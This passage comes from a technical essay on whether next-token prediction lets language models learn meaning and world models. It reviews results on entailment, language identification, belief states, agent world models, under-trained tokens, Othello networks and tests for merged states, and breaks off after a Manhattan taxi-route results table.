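For example, suppose the only sentences are that John has at least one cat, at least two cats or at least three cats, and speakers are equally likely to believe that he has none, one, two or three. The end marker counts as a sentence that is always true, so a speaker who believes John has k cats has k + 1 equally likely options at each step. "At least two" followed by "at least one" has probability 1/4 × (1/9 + 1/16) = 0.043. "At least two" said twice has the same probability, so "at least two" entails "at least one". "At least one" followed by "at least two" also has probability 0.043, but "at least one" said twice has probability 1/4 × (1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16) = 0.106, so "at least one" does not entail "at least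 two".

The test works because the probability of xx is a sum of positive terms, one for each belief that makes x true. The probability of xy is the same sum without the terms for beliefs that make y false. The two are equal only if no belief makes x true and y false.

The test requires every possible belief to have positive probability, which Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen assume. If nobody believed that John had exactly two cats, only speakers who believed he had at least three would say "at least two". The test would then wrongly indicate that having at least two cats entails having at least three.

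Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem is about "Gricean" speakers, whom the authors name after the philosopher Paul Grice. These speakers prefer sentences that give the listener more information and cost less effort to say. The test is now

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. If x entails y, then saying y after x adds no information, and neither does stopping. The ratio on the left therefore depends only on how much more effort it takes to say y than to stop. The ratio on the right measures this difference in a case where y certainly adds nothing, which is when the speaker has just said it.

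The test therefore depends on the probability of yy, a text that such speakers seldom write. This probability is positive, so a model with zero excess loss estimates it exactly, but a large error in it hardly affects the average loss. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen conclude that training on log loss does little to make a model estimate it well unless the model's inductive biases help.

Estimating the probabilities of texts by counting them in a corpus takes a great deal of data. If a text has probability 10^(−9), their bound requires about 2 × 10^12 sampled texts to estimate its log probability to within 0.1 nats with 95 per cent confidence. They estimate that the test needs about 10^10 training sentences to compare four-word sentences and about 10^17 to compare ten-word sentences. In a simulation with three possible worlds and seven utterances, a model that predicted from the last two utterances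 was better than raw counts at separating entailed pairs from others, because it could estimate the probabilities of texts missing from the sample.

*Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applied the test to language models trained on real text, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. On the standard entailment datasets, the test detected entailment better than chance, but in the opposite direction from the theory. Entailed sentences tended to be more probable than the theory predicts. The predicted direction worked better for some constructions, such as sentences with "and" or "or".

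To see why, they took runs of six sentences from books, news, reviews and other sources, and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. After they removed mistakes by hand, the share of entailed sentences ranged from 0.24 per cent in Wikipedia to 1.88 per cent in a news collection. Suppose an entailed sentence competes with just one equally long alternative that carries 10 nats of information. A Gricean speaker would choose the entailed sentence at most about five times in 100,000, and even the Wikipedia figure is about 50 times higher than that. People repeated themselves for emphasis and wrote summaries and conclusions.

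The original test can also mistake a pair that nearly contradict each other for an entailment, as Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen acknowledged in an erratum. So even with perfect coverage, the test depends on a correct account of why people write what they write. They also prove a more general result without assuming Gricean speakers. Text probabilities determine any relation between meanings, provided that any two candidate accounts of the meanings give different probabilities to at least one text. Such a text plays the same role as a distinguishing continuation that occurs in the data. The proof doesn't show how to find these texts or calculate the relation from them.

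### The octopus and the bear

Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen were replying to Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), which contains a well-known thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. It then cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

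The octopus can manage small talk. But then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus can't give useful advice because it has never connected words with the things they refer to. In their view, learning from text alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

If no earlier message resembles A's request, the octopus has met an unsupported prefix. Its training gives it no reason to prefer good advice, because every possible answer is compatible with zero excess loss on the earlier messages. The same would be true of an octopus that had watched the islands through a camera before any bear arrived. There is no guarantee in either case because the training data lacked the situation, whether that data was text or video.

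The octopus could still give sensible advice if it can work it out from other things it has learned. A camera might have shown it people using sticks against other animals, but earlier messages might also have described this. The disagreement is then about how much text reveals about the world, and Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen offer a reason to think it reveals a lot. People write to inform each other, so what they choose to write reveals something about what the sentences mean. Their theorem makes this precise and counts against the claim that text can't convey meaning even in principle. It doesn't guarantee good advice about the bear, because it concerns the probabilities of texts under the distribution the model has learned.

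The octopus has also read only two people's messages. A model trained on a large part of the internet has many accounts of bear attacks in its training data, so that data covers this particular request.

### Learning from every valid string

Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967) describes a learner that sees one valid string after another and guesses the language after each. A language here is a set of strings. The learner succeeds if it eventually guesses the correct language and never changes its guess after that. Gold requires every string of the language to appear at some point.

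Success may be impossible even with this much coverage. Suppose the candidates include all finite languages and at least one infinite language. An adversary can repeat a few strings of the infinite language until the learner guesses the language containing only those strings. The learner must eventually guess this, or it would fail when that language was the true one. The adversary then adds another string of the infinite language, waits for the learner to guess the enlarged set, and repeats the process. Every string of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner never settles on a guess. The languages that finite automata recognise form such a collection, so no learner can identify all of them from valid strings alone.

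At any point, Gold's learner has seen only finitely many strings, so it can't tell whether a missing string is forbidden or still to come. A model that is optimal on data with full support doesn't have this problem, because zero excess loss means it has the exact probabilities, including the zeros.

If every candidate language is finite, the learner can succeed by always guessing the set of strings it has seen. The coverage condition is essential here, because if a valid string never appears, the learner settles on a language without it.

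In *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024), Kleinberg and Mullainathan require only that the learner reach a point after which every string it generates is valid and new. They prove that this is possible for any finite or infinite list of candidate languages, each itself infinite, again provided that every valid string eventually appears. Their learner considers only candidates that fit the strings so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that also fits, and it generates from the last of these. Because every valid string eventually appears, any candidate that lacks one is eventually ruled out.

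Without this condition, their learner can generate invalid sequences. Suppose the first candidate is a lift serving the ground floor and three floors above it, and the second is a lift serving a basement, the ground floor and two floors above it. The second is correct, but the logs never include a journey to the basement, so the first always fits them. Because the second allows journeys to the basement, it isn't contained in the first, and the learner keeps generating from the first. It may output UUU, which would take the actual lift above its top floor.

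A more cautious learner avoids this error by generating only strings that several candidates have in common. It goes through the fitting candidates in order and adds each one to a group if the whole group would still share infinitely many strings. Eventually, every candidate listed before the correct one either has been ruled out or contains all the strings that will ever appear. If infinitely many different strings appear, the group then includes the correct language, so everything the learner generates from then on is valid. Generating valid strings therefore doesn't require full coverage, at least for a learner that can determine which groups share infinitely many strings, though this learner may never generate a journey to the basement.

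### Forecasts along the sequence that occurs

Blackwell and Dubins's *Merging of Opinions with Increasing Information* (1962) assumes that a forecaster watching a single sequence gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true distribution, including events that depend on the whole infinite sequence. Then, with probability 1, the forecaster's probabilities for the rest of the sequence merge with the true ones, meaning that the largest difference over all future events goes to zero.

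Giving positive probability to every finite sequence does not guarantee that forecasts for the whole future will approach the truth in Blackwell and Dubins's sense. Suppose someone forecasts the tosses of a fair coin but initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. This forecaster gives probability zero to the event that the long-run share of heads is exactly one half, although this happens with probability 1. The forecasts for the next toss approach one half, but the forecasts for the whole future never approach the truth in this sense.

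Their assumption requires the forecaster to cover the true distribution, which may itself give zero probability to sequences the rules allow. For example, suppose a forecaster thinks the top floor is equally likely to be the third or the fourth. If nobody ever goes above the second floor, each log is equally probable under both hypotheses, so the forecaster stays undecided forever. Its forecasts can be perfect from the start even though it never learns whether another U is possible after UUU.

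The theorem also guarantees little about predictions after any particular short prefix, even a supported one, because it describes what happens as the observed sequence grows without limit. A forecaster may be wrong after the first ten tokens and improve only later.

### Low loss and indistinguishable continuations

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, by Cao and Vempala, concerns models that have a low loss but aren't exactly optimal. Cao and Vempala consider a distinguisher, a program that reads a prefix and the next k tokens and answers 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it answers 1 when the model generated the k tokens and how often it answers 1 when they come from a real document, averaged over prefixes from the training distribution.

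Minimizing the loss of a sufficiently large recurrent network provably ensures that no distinguisher of limited size has an advantage above a chosen ε. A procedure that compares the best networks of two sizes achieves this with probability at least 0.9, assuming that training finds the network with the lowest loss at each size.

The proof uses a distinguisher to improve a model. If the distinguisher answers 1 more often on the model's continuations than on real ones, the model can be corrected by making the continuations that get a 1 less likely. With an advantage of α, this correction can lower the loss by at least α²/(4k) nats per token. A slightly larger network can include the distinguisher and make the correction, so if the larger network barely lowers the loss, no such distinguisher can have a large advantage.

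For k = 50 and ε = 0.01, the smallest improvement that counts is 5 × 10^(−7) nats per token. If people open the unlocked door once in a million steps, merging the locked and unlocked doors increases the loss by only 3.5 × 10^(−7) nats per token, which is below this threshold. More generally, a situation that makes up a share f of all positions can contribute at most f to the advantage, so if f is below 1 per cent, a distinguisher that uses only this situation can't reach an advantage of 0.01, even if the model always fails there.

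Cao and Vempala's theorem doesn't need full support, because its conclusion is an average over the training distribution. They mention training data made up of multi-step calculations that a small network can check. The theorem implies that the model's continuations would pass the check nearly as often as real ones, but only on average over calculations like those in the data.

### Belief states in transformers

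*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) connects optimal prediction with what happens inside a network. The paper treats the source of the text as a hidden Markov model, which has a set of hidden states and, at each step, randomly emits a token and moves to a new state. An observer who sees only the tokens can calculate the probability of each hidden state. These probabilities are the observer's belief state, and they are all the observer needs from the past to predict the entire future.

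They trained transformers on two simple sources and looked for these probabilities in the residual stream, the set of numbers that one layer of a transformer passes to the next. For Mess3, a source with three hidden states, a linear map from the final layer's 64 numbers reproduced the belief states closely. In the second source, Random–Random–XOR, different belief states often give the same prediction for the next token. No single layer represented these belief states well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the network's belief states had an R² of 0.95 with the true distances, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token predictions.

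Some of the information a network has now may affect only its later predictions. A recurrent network that predicts as well as possible must therefore keep all the information about the past that is relevant to the entire future, according to a result that Shai and colleagues take from Shalizi and Crutchfield. Because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens, they only hypothesize that the same is true of transformers, and their experiments support the hypothesis. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) goes further, crediting them with showing that loss-minimizing transformers must represent the entire future.

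Optimal prediction doesn't require the linear representation of belief states that Shai and colleagues found. They mention a transformer with hand-chosen parameters that solves the Random–Random–XOR task perfectly without this linear representation.

The theory covers only supported prefixes, because the formula for a belief state divides by the probability of the prefix and is undefined when that probability is zero. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) accordingly includes only the belief states that an observer can reach from the initial one by seeing tokens. The definition in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* has the same limit, because the equality it requires may fail on prefixes with a total probability of zero.

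*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) adds that two prefixes with the same belief state can't affect the future differently, where "the future" means continuations under the data distribution. Shai and colleagues expect networks to represent belief states over the smallest source that generates the data. For the door that nobody opens, this source has a single hidden state, so there is only one belief state, and it carries no information about the lock.

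Their experiments don't test a case like this. Both sources are stationary and ergodic, so a long enough run returns to every hidden state. In Mess3, every hidden state can emit every token, so every string is supported. Random–Random–XOR has unsupported strings. It repeatedly emits two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they are the same. Five ones in a row can't occur, because they would include a complete group of three, and a group that starts with two ones must end in 0. The theory doesn't define a belief state after such a string, so there is none to compare with the network's activity.

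### Agents that succeed in many situations

Two theorems about agents make assumptions about what the agent can do, not about its training data. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that observes part of its environment and then makes a decision that doesn't change the environment, such as how to classify an image. They suppose that the agent decides optimally after a wide range of changes to the environment, including changes that force a variable to take a particular value, and random mixtures of such changes. For almost all tasks of this kind, one can then work out a causal model of everything in the environment that affects the agent's success.

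The method finds the mixtures of changes at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose decision A is better than decision B after one change and worse after another. In a random mixture of the two changes, the agent switches when the expected gain from choosing A equals the expected loss. If it switches when the first change has probability 0.25, the gain from choosing A after the first change must be three times the loss from choosing it after the second. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the causal model. If the agent's decisions are only close to optimal, the comparisons give an approximate model, which may leave out weak causal links.

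Coverage here means the range of changes under which the agent must do well. An agent that has to do well only under the conditions of its training data may not need a causal model. In the shop example, an agent can predict how busy the street is from whether the door is unlocked, without knowing whether unlocking the door attracts people. It needs to know that only if it must also predict well after someone unlocks the door at midnight.

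Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead. Their agent sees the full state of an environment with finitely many states, each of which it can reach from every other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, or a choice between such sequences, and it achieves each goal at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. If P is the probability that an action leads from one state to another, the agent's choices determine an estimate of P with an error of at most

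√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

The estimate comes from offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as making an action succeed at most 30 times in 100 attempts or making it succeed more than 30 times. Varying this threshold and noting where the agent's choice changes shows roughly how often the action succeeds.

If an agent does as well as the best possible agent on goals of up to 51 steps, the error is at most 0.1 when P is 0.5 and at most 0.006, or six times P, when P is 0.001. The agent may therefore have no information about rare events, much as a low average loss allows large errors after rare prefixes. An agent that only needs to reach goals with its next action reveals nothing about P.

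Richens and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small subset of the goals. They also tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee. The recovered models still had low average error when the agents did well on average at long goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result and proves that less general agents already contain enough information to recover a model.

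For a lift controller, these goals would include reaching the third floor and coming down again, so its choices would have to reflect what happens on that floor. The theorem doesn't show how the controller learned to do this if nobody went there during its training. It assumes broad competence and derives a world model from it, but a low training loss establishes competence only on the training distribution.

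### The coverage assumptions compared

| Result | Coverage assumed | Conclusion without it |
|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues: exact next-token prediction is equivalent to recovering the automaton | Correct predictions after every valid sequence | An optimal model can generate exactly the supported continuations after each supported prefix |
| Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen: text probabilities reveal entailment | Every possible belief has positive probability, and the model is accurate on rare redundant texts | Sentences that speakers always believe together may look like entailments, and errors on redundant texts may spoil the test |
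| Gold: a learner can identify some classes of languages | Every valid string eventually appears | The learner may settle on a language that lacks the missing strings |
| Kleinberg and Mullainathan: a learner can eventually generate only new, valid strings | Every valid string eventually appears | A cautious learner still succeeds if infinitely many different strings appear, but it may never generate some kinds of valid string |
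| Blackwell and Dubins: forecasts approach the truth | The forecaster gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in truth | Forecasts of the whole future may never approach the truth |
| Cao and Vempala: low loss makes continuations hard to tell from real ones | None beyond the training distribution | Unchanged, since the result is an average over training prefixes |
| Shai and colleagues: an optimal predictor keeps all information relevant to the future (a hypothesis for transformers) | None beyond the data distribution | Unchanged, but the predictor may lose differences that matter only in continuations that never occur |
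| Richens and Everitt: robust agents have learned a causal model | Good decisions after all mixtures of a wide class of changes | Success under the training conditions may be compatible with several causal models |
| Richens and colleagues: general agents have learned a world model | Competence at many long goals, in an environment where every state is reachable | No guarantee about parts of the environment that don't affect the agent's goals |

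## What networks predict where the data say nothing

A trained network predicts after unsupported prefixes using parameters that training adjusted on other prefixes, so these predictions depend on how the network computes them.

### A table, an automaton and a network

In the door logs, people lock the door (L), unlock it (U) or walk past (w) with equal probability, and nobody ever opens it (o). A lookup table, a one-state automaton and a network can all predict these logs almost optimally, but they use different methods to predict what follows unlocking and then opening the door (Uo).

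The lookup table stores a separate next-token distribution for each prefix. Training changes only the entries for prefixes that occur in the data, and Uo never does, so its entry keeps its starting value. If every entry starts uniform, the table gives o a probability of 1/4 after Uo, even though it has learned to give o a probability near 0 after U.

The smallest automaton for the logs has a single state, in which L, U and w each have probability 1/3. It has no arrow for o, so someone has to add one before it can read Uo. If the arrow leads back to the same state, the automaton gives L, U and w equal probabilities after both Uo and Lo. If it leads to a reject state, nothing can follow either prefix. Either way, the automaton uses the same state for the locked and unlocked door.

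A network converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and processes the embeddings with the same parameters whatever the prefix. A change that improves the prediction after U therefore usually changes the prediction after Uo too. Since o is never the next token in the logs, training lowers its score after every supported prefix, and probably after Uo as well. The network is then likely to behave much like the automaton whose arrow leads back to the same state.

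The network may still distinguish a locked door from an unlocked one internally, however, because L and U start with different embeddings. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained linear classifiers to read the contents of each square of an Othello board from a network's internal activity. Even when the network's parameters were random, the classifiers were wrong about only 27 to 29 per cent of squares, compared with 47 per cent for always guessing "empty". A random network preserves some information about its input, so a distinction that doesn't help prediction can survive because nothing removes it.

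### Tokens missing from the training data

Real vocabularies contain tokens like o. Developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they train the model on, so some tokens may appear rarely or never in the training data. Land and Bartolo (*Fishing for Magikarp*, 2024) searched for such tokens in a wide range of open models and typically confirmed between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the vocabulary as under-trained.

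Many models have two vectors for each token, an input embedding for reading it and an output embedding for scoring it as the next token. If a token is missing from the training text, the loss never changes its input embedding. The vector either stays near its starting value or shrinks towards zero because of weight decay, which is commonly used and makes parameters slightly smaller at every step. If each step removes 0.003 per cent of the vector's length, only 5 per cent is left after 100,000 steps. The output embedding does change, because the network scores the whole vocabulary at every position and each step pushes the missing token's score down.

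To confirm that a token was under-trained, Land and Bartolo used repetitive prompts after which a model gives an ordinary token a high probability. An under-trained token got less than 1 per cent, although a reader could easily continue the pattern. The model has learned to repeat tokens in general, but to repeat this one it has to recognise it from an embedding that training never shaped, then produce it even though training has only lowered its score.

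The number of under-trained tokens depends on how well a model's training data match its tokenizer. GPT-NeoX 20B has a tokenizer built from its own training data, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 under-trained tokens among 993 candidates. OLMo 7B uses the same tokenizer but different training data, and they confirmed 178. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp" is under-trained in GPT-J but not among the confirmed cases in GPT-2, although the two models share a tokenizer.

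### Unfamiliar instructions

A prompt can also be unsupported even when all its tokens are common. Tong and colleagues study prompts that consist of an instruction, N worked examples and a query. In one of their cases, a speaker of Indian English writes "revert" to mean "reply". If the word only meant undoing changes in the training data, this instruction never appeared there with the task the user has in mind.

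The Bayes predictor works out the task from the prompt. To compare a competing task t with the intended task t*, it multiplies their prior odds by

P(instruction | t) / P(instruction | t*)

and by a similar ratio for each worked example. If the instruction never accompanies the intended task, the denominator is zero and the ratio has no finite value.

Tong and colleagues use the transformer's architecture to determine the missing value. They represent instructions by their embeddings and draw a straight line from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. The transformer's score equals the logarithm of the true ratio at the familiar instructions and extends that logarithm along the line. The usual transformer operations are analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them near every point, so the score is still finite at the end of the line.

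The resulting value doesn't depend on the number of examples, so enough examples can outweigh it. Suppose the unfamiliar instruction favours the competing task by 1,000 to 1, and each example is typically twice as probable under the intended task. Ten examples roughly cancel the instruction's effect, and after 20 the odds are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the intended task. But if each example comes with a different unfamiliar instruction that favours the competing task by 3 to 1, adding examples makes the prediction worse.

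For a single unfamiliar instruction used throughout the prompt, the theorem says that for large enough N

|M(y | prompt) − P(y | query, t*)| ≤ β e^(−αN) + ε,

where M(y | prompt) is the probability that the actual model gives to answer y. The rate α measures how well an average example distinguishes the intended task from its closest rival, and β collects effects that don't grow with N, including the effect of the instruction. The theorem assumes that the intended task occurred in training and that examples can distinguish any two tasks. The last term, ε, limits how far the actual model can be from the theory's reference predictor. It is the gap between them at the familiar instruction, plus the length of the line multiplied by how fast the two predictors can change along it.

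More examples don't necessarily reduce ε, and analyticity doesn't keep it small. Tong and colleagues show this with a polynomial that equals zero at the embedding of every familiar instruction and one at the embedding of the unfamiliar instruction. Adding a multiple of this polynomial to one of a predictor's output scores doesn't change any prediction after a familiar instruction, but it can change the prediction after the unfamiliar one by any amount. They don't claim that a particular transformer could represent this polynomial.

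They measured the gap in five small transformers trained on addition, subtraction and multiplication in modular arithmetic, where they could calculate the reference predictions. They moved the instruction's embedding away from a familiar one and recorded the largest difference in the probability of any answer:

| Distance from a familiar instruction, relative to the typical distance between familiar ones | Average gap, 1 example | Average gap, 64 examples |
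|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

With 64 examples, the reference should be close to the right answer, so a gap of 0.46 suggests that the models were still far from that answer. The theory therefore describes these models well only near familiar instructions. A new instruction that is as far from the familiar ones as they are from each other is already too far away.

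Tong and colleagues also tested Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large language model, on three-digit addition. When every example used × in place of +, the log probabilities of the correct digits settled as the number of examples rose to 50. When the examples switched at random between ×, / and −, the log probabilities kept fluctuating. The experiment used a single query, and nobody knows whether the model's training data lacked such prompts.

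### Rules that agree on the data

Sometimes an unsupported prefix contains familiar tokens in a new order. Suppose people do open the unlocked door, but no log in the data begins with w, so the prefix wU is unsupported. A network may have learned that o can follow whenever the latest L or U was a U, and this rule also gives the right answer after wU. To predict anything else, the network would have to recognise logs that begin with w and treat them as an exception, which wouldn't lower its loss. Its predictions after wU are likely to match the world because the rule is simpler to compute without the exception.

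But several simple rules may fit the data equally well. Suppose the people in the logs always alternate between unlocking and locking the door. A network could then tell whether the door is unlocked by checking whether the latest turn of the key was a U, whether there have been more U's than L's, or whether the total number of turns is odd. These rules agree on all the data but not on other valid prefixes:

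| Prefix | Occurs in the data | Latest turn is U | More U's than L's | Odd number of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | yes | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
| UL | yes | locked | locked | locked |
| UU | no | unlocked | unlocked | locked |
| UUL | no | locked | unlocked | unlocked |

Only the first rule is right about the door, but all three have the same training loss. Which one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to learn some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. The architecture, initial parameters and training procedure all contribute to this bias.

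### The withheld Othello opening

Li and colleagues tested whether their Othello network could predict legal moves in games with an opening that was absent from its training data. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network was trained only on the names of the squares played, in 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the move it gave the highest probability was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training.

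The first player has four possible opening moves, C5, D6, E3 and F4, which are equivalent by symmetry. Li and colleagues trained another network on 20 million games that never opened with C5, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate was only 0.02 per cent. If this figure is an average over ordinary test games, a quarter of those games began with C5. If the error rate in the other games was 0.01 per cent, the rate in the C5 games would still be only about 0.05 per cent.

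The network can't have memorised the games that began with C5, but its training games may have reached many of the same boards. Li and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. For example, C5, C6, D6 and D6, C6, C5 produce identical positions with the same player to move. The training data excluded the first sequence but allowed the second, so an unsupported prefix and a supported one share a world state. Only the boards reached after one or two moves are certain to be new, because none of the replies to C5 is a legal opening move.

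The experiment is therefore good evidence that the network can handle new orders of moves, but weaker evidence about boards that never occurred in training. The conditions also helped the network, because the square C5 appears later in games with other openings, so its embedding was well trained, and discs change colour the same way whatever the opening. The error rate measures only whether the most probable move is legal, so it could be low even if the network gave some probability to illegal moves or missed some legal ones.

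### A shortcut that depends on counting

In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) trained transformers to report the state of an automaton after each token of a random 100-token sequence. For each of the 19 automata they tried, the best of 20 training runs was more than 99 per cent accurate on new sequences from the same distribution.

One of these automata tracks parity, which is whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. A recurrent network can update the parity one token at a time. A transformer with only a few layers can't carry out 100 updates in a row, but it can count all the ones at once and then look up in a learned table whether the total is odd.

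To learn to update the parity, a network needs to see only four transitions, one for each combination of state and token. A typical sequence contains all four within its first few tokens. The counting method requires learning the right answer for every total up to 100. When zeros and ones are equally likely, only about three sequences in ten million contain 75 or more ones, so a million training sequences will probably include none.

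Liu and colleagues found the errors that the counting method would produce. The transformers' accuracy fell when ones were more or less common than in training, and it was lower on sequences with unusual totals. It also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, made no errors in these tests. Transformers could match them on longer sequences if they were trained to write out the intermediate states and attend mainly to recent tokens.

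Every sequence of 100 zeros and ones has positive probability in this experiment, so the errors on unusual totals arise because the training sample is finite. The sample covers both parity states thoroughly but omits some of the totals that the transformer apparently uses. Covering the world's states well may not be enough to prevent errors if the network computes something other than those states.

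### Local rules in the Othello network

The Othello network may also rely on shortcuts. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), an interim report on reverse-engineering the network, proposes that it works out the board from many rules, each covering a small area. One rule is that if a player has just moved to A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. Some neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corner moves are rarely legal early in a game.

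The report counts 1,036 patterns of discs that make a move legal. Individual neurons in three of the later layers detect 75 per cent of them almost perfectly. The report doesn't rule out that the network has also learned a more compact algorithm.

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, found that short decision trees describe 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well. They then switched off the neurons associated with a particular pattern. For squares outside the central 16, this reduced a move's probability to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of the positions where that pattern made the move legal, compared with 0.8 per cent of the positions where a different pattern did. The neurons contribute to the predictions, but the modest effect means that other mechanisms do too.

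A set of local rules isn't necessarily a poor model of the game. One reader of the 2024 report commented that any program that checks moves in parallel would look like a mass of unrelated checks. Another noted that the obvious algorithm takes up to 60 sequential steps, while the network has eight layers.

Whether the network had to learn each rule separately matters more for unsupported prefixes. If it did, withholding the C5 opening would do little harm, because the same local patterns occur after other openings. Withholding every game in which a particular pattern makes a corner move legal could do much more harm. A network that applied one general rule to the whole board might still predict that corner move correctly.

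Networks can share what they learn between games. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on two versions of Othello. The networks represented the board in largely the same way for versions with different rules, and the representations differed mainly where the rules conflicted. When the versions differed only in the names of the squares, the two representations were almost identical after a rotation. But the training data covered both versions, so the experiment doesn't show what a network would do with a pattern it had never seen in either.

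### Training the network to update a state

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* changes the training so that a transformer behaves more like a recurrent network. It adds a small second network that takes the transformer's final-layer activity after a prefix and the next token, and predicts the activity after that token. Two new terms in the loss penalise differences between the predicted and actual activity, and between the next-token distributions that the two would produce. After training, the transformer can generate text without the second network.

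The paper proves that if the next-token predictions and the updates are both exactly right under the data distribution, the activity after each prefix is a belief state. This is because the activity determines the probabilities of the next token, and the activity and that token together determine the next activity, and so on to the end of the sequence. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this, because a transformer can look back at earlier tokens.

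The paper reports higher accuracy, more compact representations and better planning than ordinary training produces in tests of world modelling, reasoning, planning and language modelling. The second network can also draft several tokens for the transformer to check in parallel, which makes text generation up to 3.3 times faster.

An update rule gives the right state after a new prefix if it is correct for every combination of state and token along the way. This is why a recurrent network can track parity in sequences much longer than those it trained on. But in the logs where people alternate between unlocking and locking, the state after the prefix UU depends on what U does to a door that is already unlocked. No log contains this combination, so the added loss terms can't train the network on it.

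The new terms don't prevent free merging either. In the logs where nobody opens the door, a network can satisfy both terms perfectly whether its final-layer activity never changes or records whether the door is locked. If the method favours compact representations, it may even make merging more likely.

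## Tests for merged states and what they found

A low training loss doesn't show whether a network has merged states, so researchers have to test for merging directly. Two common tests can miss it. One checks whether the network's next token is valid, and the other checks whether a simple classifier can predict the world state from the network's internal activity.

### What validity checks and probes leave out

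A next-token test gives the model prefixes from new sequences and checks whether its most probable next token is valid. In the door example, a program that always predicts that someone walks past (w) gets a perfect score, because w is valid whether or not the door is locked. The test covers only one token ahead, so it can miss differences between states that appear only in later tokens, as in cumulative Connect-4. It also doesn't check whether the model allows the other valid tokens.

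A probe is a simple classifier trained to read the world state from a network's activity. If the probe is accurate, the activity contains the state, but the network's predictions may not depend on it. A network that records the state of the door nobody opens would pass the probe test even though its predictions merge the two states.

A probe can also fail because the researcher chose the wrong labels. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, recount that linear probes performed poorly at classifying Othello discs as black or white. Later linear probes had error rates below 10 per cent because they classified each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move.

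### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues compare whole continuations instead. In their tests, a model accepts a continuation after a prefix if it gives every token in it a probability above a threshold ε, usually 0.01. The model's boundary between two prefixes x and y contains the continuations that it accepts after x but rejects after y, where the rejection comes only at the last token. The rules of the world define a true boundary in the same way. Two quantities compare the boundaries:

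- *Boundary recall* is the share of the true boundary that the model accepts after x and rejects after y.
- *Boundary precision* is the share of the model's boundary that is in fact valid after x and invalid after y.

For the distinction metric, the researcher draws two different states at random, picks a prefix that leads to each, and averages recall and precision over many such pairs. A model that merges two states accepts the same continuations after both prefixes, so its recall for that pair is zero.

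To compute the compression metric, the researcher draws one state and two different prefixes that lead to it. The same continuations are valid after both, so the true boundary is empty and anything in the model's boundary is an error. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise. A low compression score therefore means that the model fails to merge prefixes that lead to the same state.

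The threshold is necessary because a softmax network gives every token a nonzero probability, but the threshold can make a correct model look wrong. If people open the unlocked door once in 1,000 steps, an optimal model gives o a probability of 0.001 after U and zero after L, so it distinguishes the states perfectly. But with ε = 0.01, the model counts as rejecting o after both prefixes, so its distinction recall is zero.

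Both boundaries are usually too large to list in full. For street maps, Vafa and colleagues listed the true boundary only for continuations of up to five tokens, and they estimated the model's boundary by generating 30 continuations. In the compression test, they generated 30 complete continuations after one prefix and checked whether the model also accepted them after the other. If the model rejected any of them, that pair of prefixes scored zero.

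### Taxi rides in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these metrics to transformers trained on routes on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. Each sequence has an origin and a destination, then turns in eight compass directions, then an end marker. The world state is the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states.

The study used three training sets. The first contains the shortest path between the start and end of each real taxi ride from early 2014. The second contains shortest paths through 50 versions of the street network, each with different random delays added to the streets. The third contains random walks, which start at a random intersection and take between 3 and 100 random turns. The destination of each walk is wherever it ends.

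| | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token validity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Probe accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
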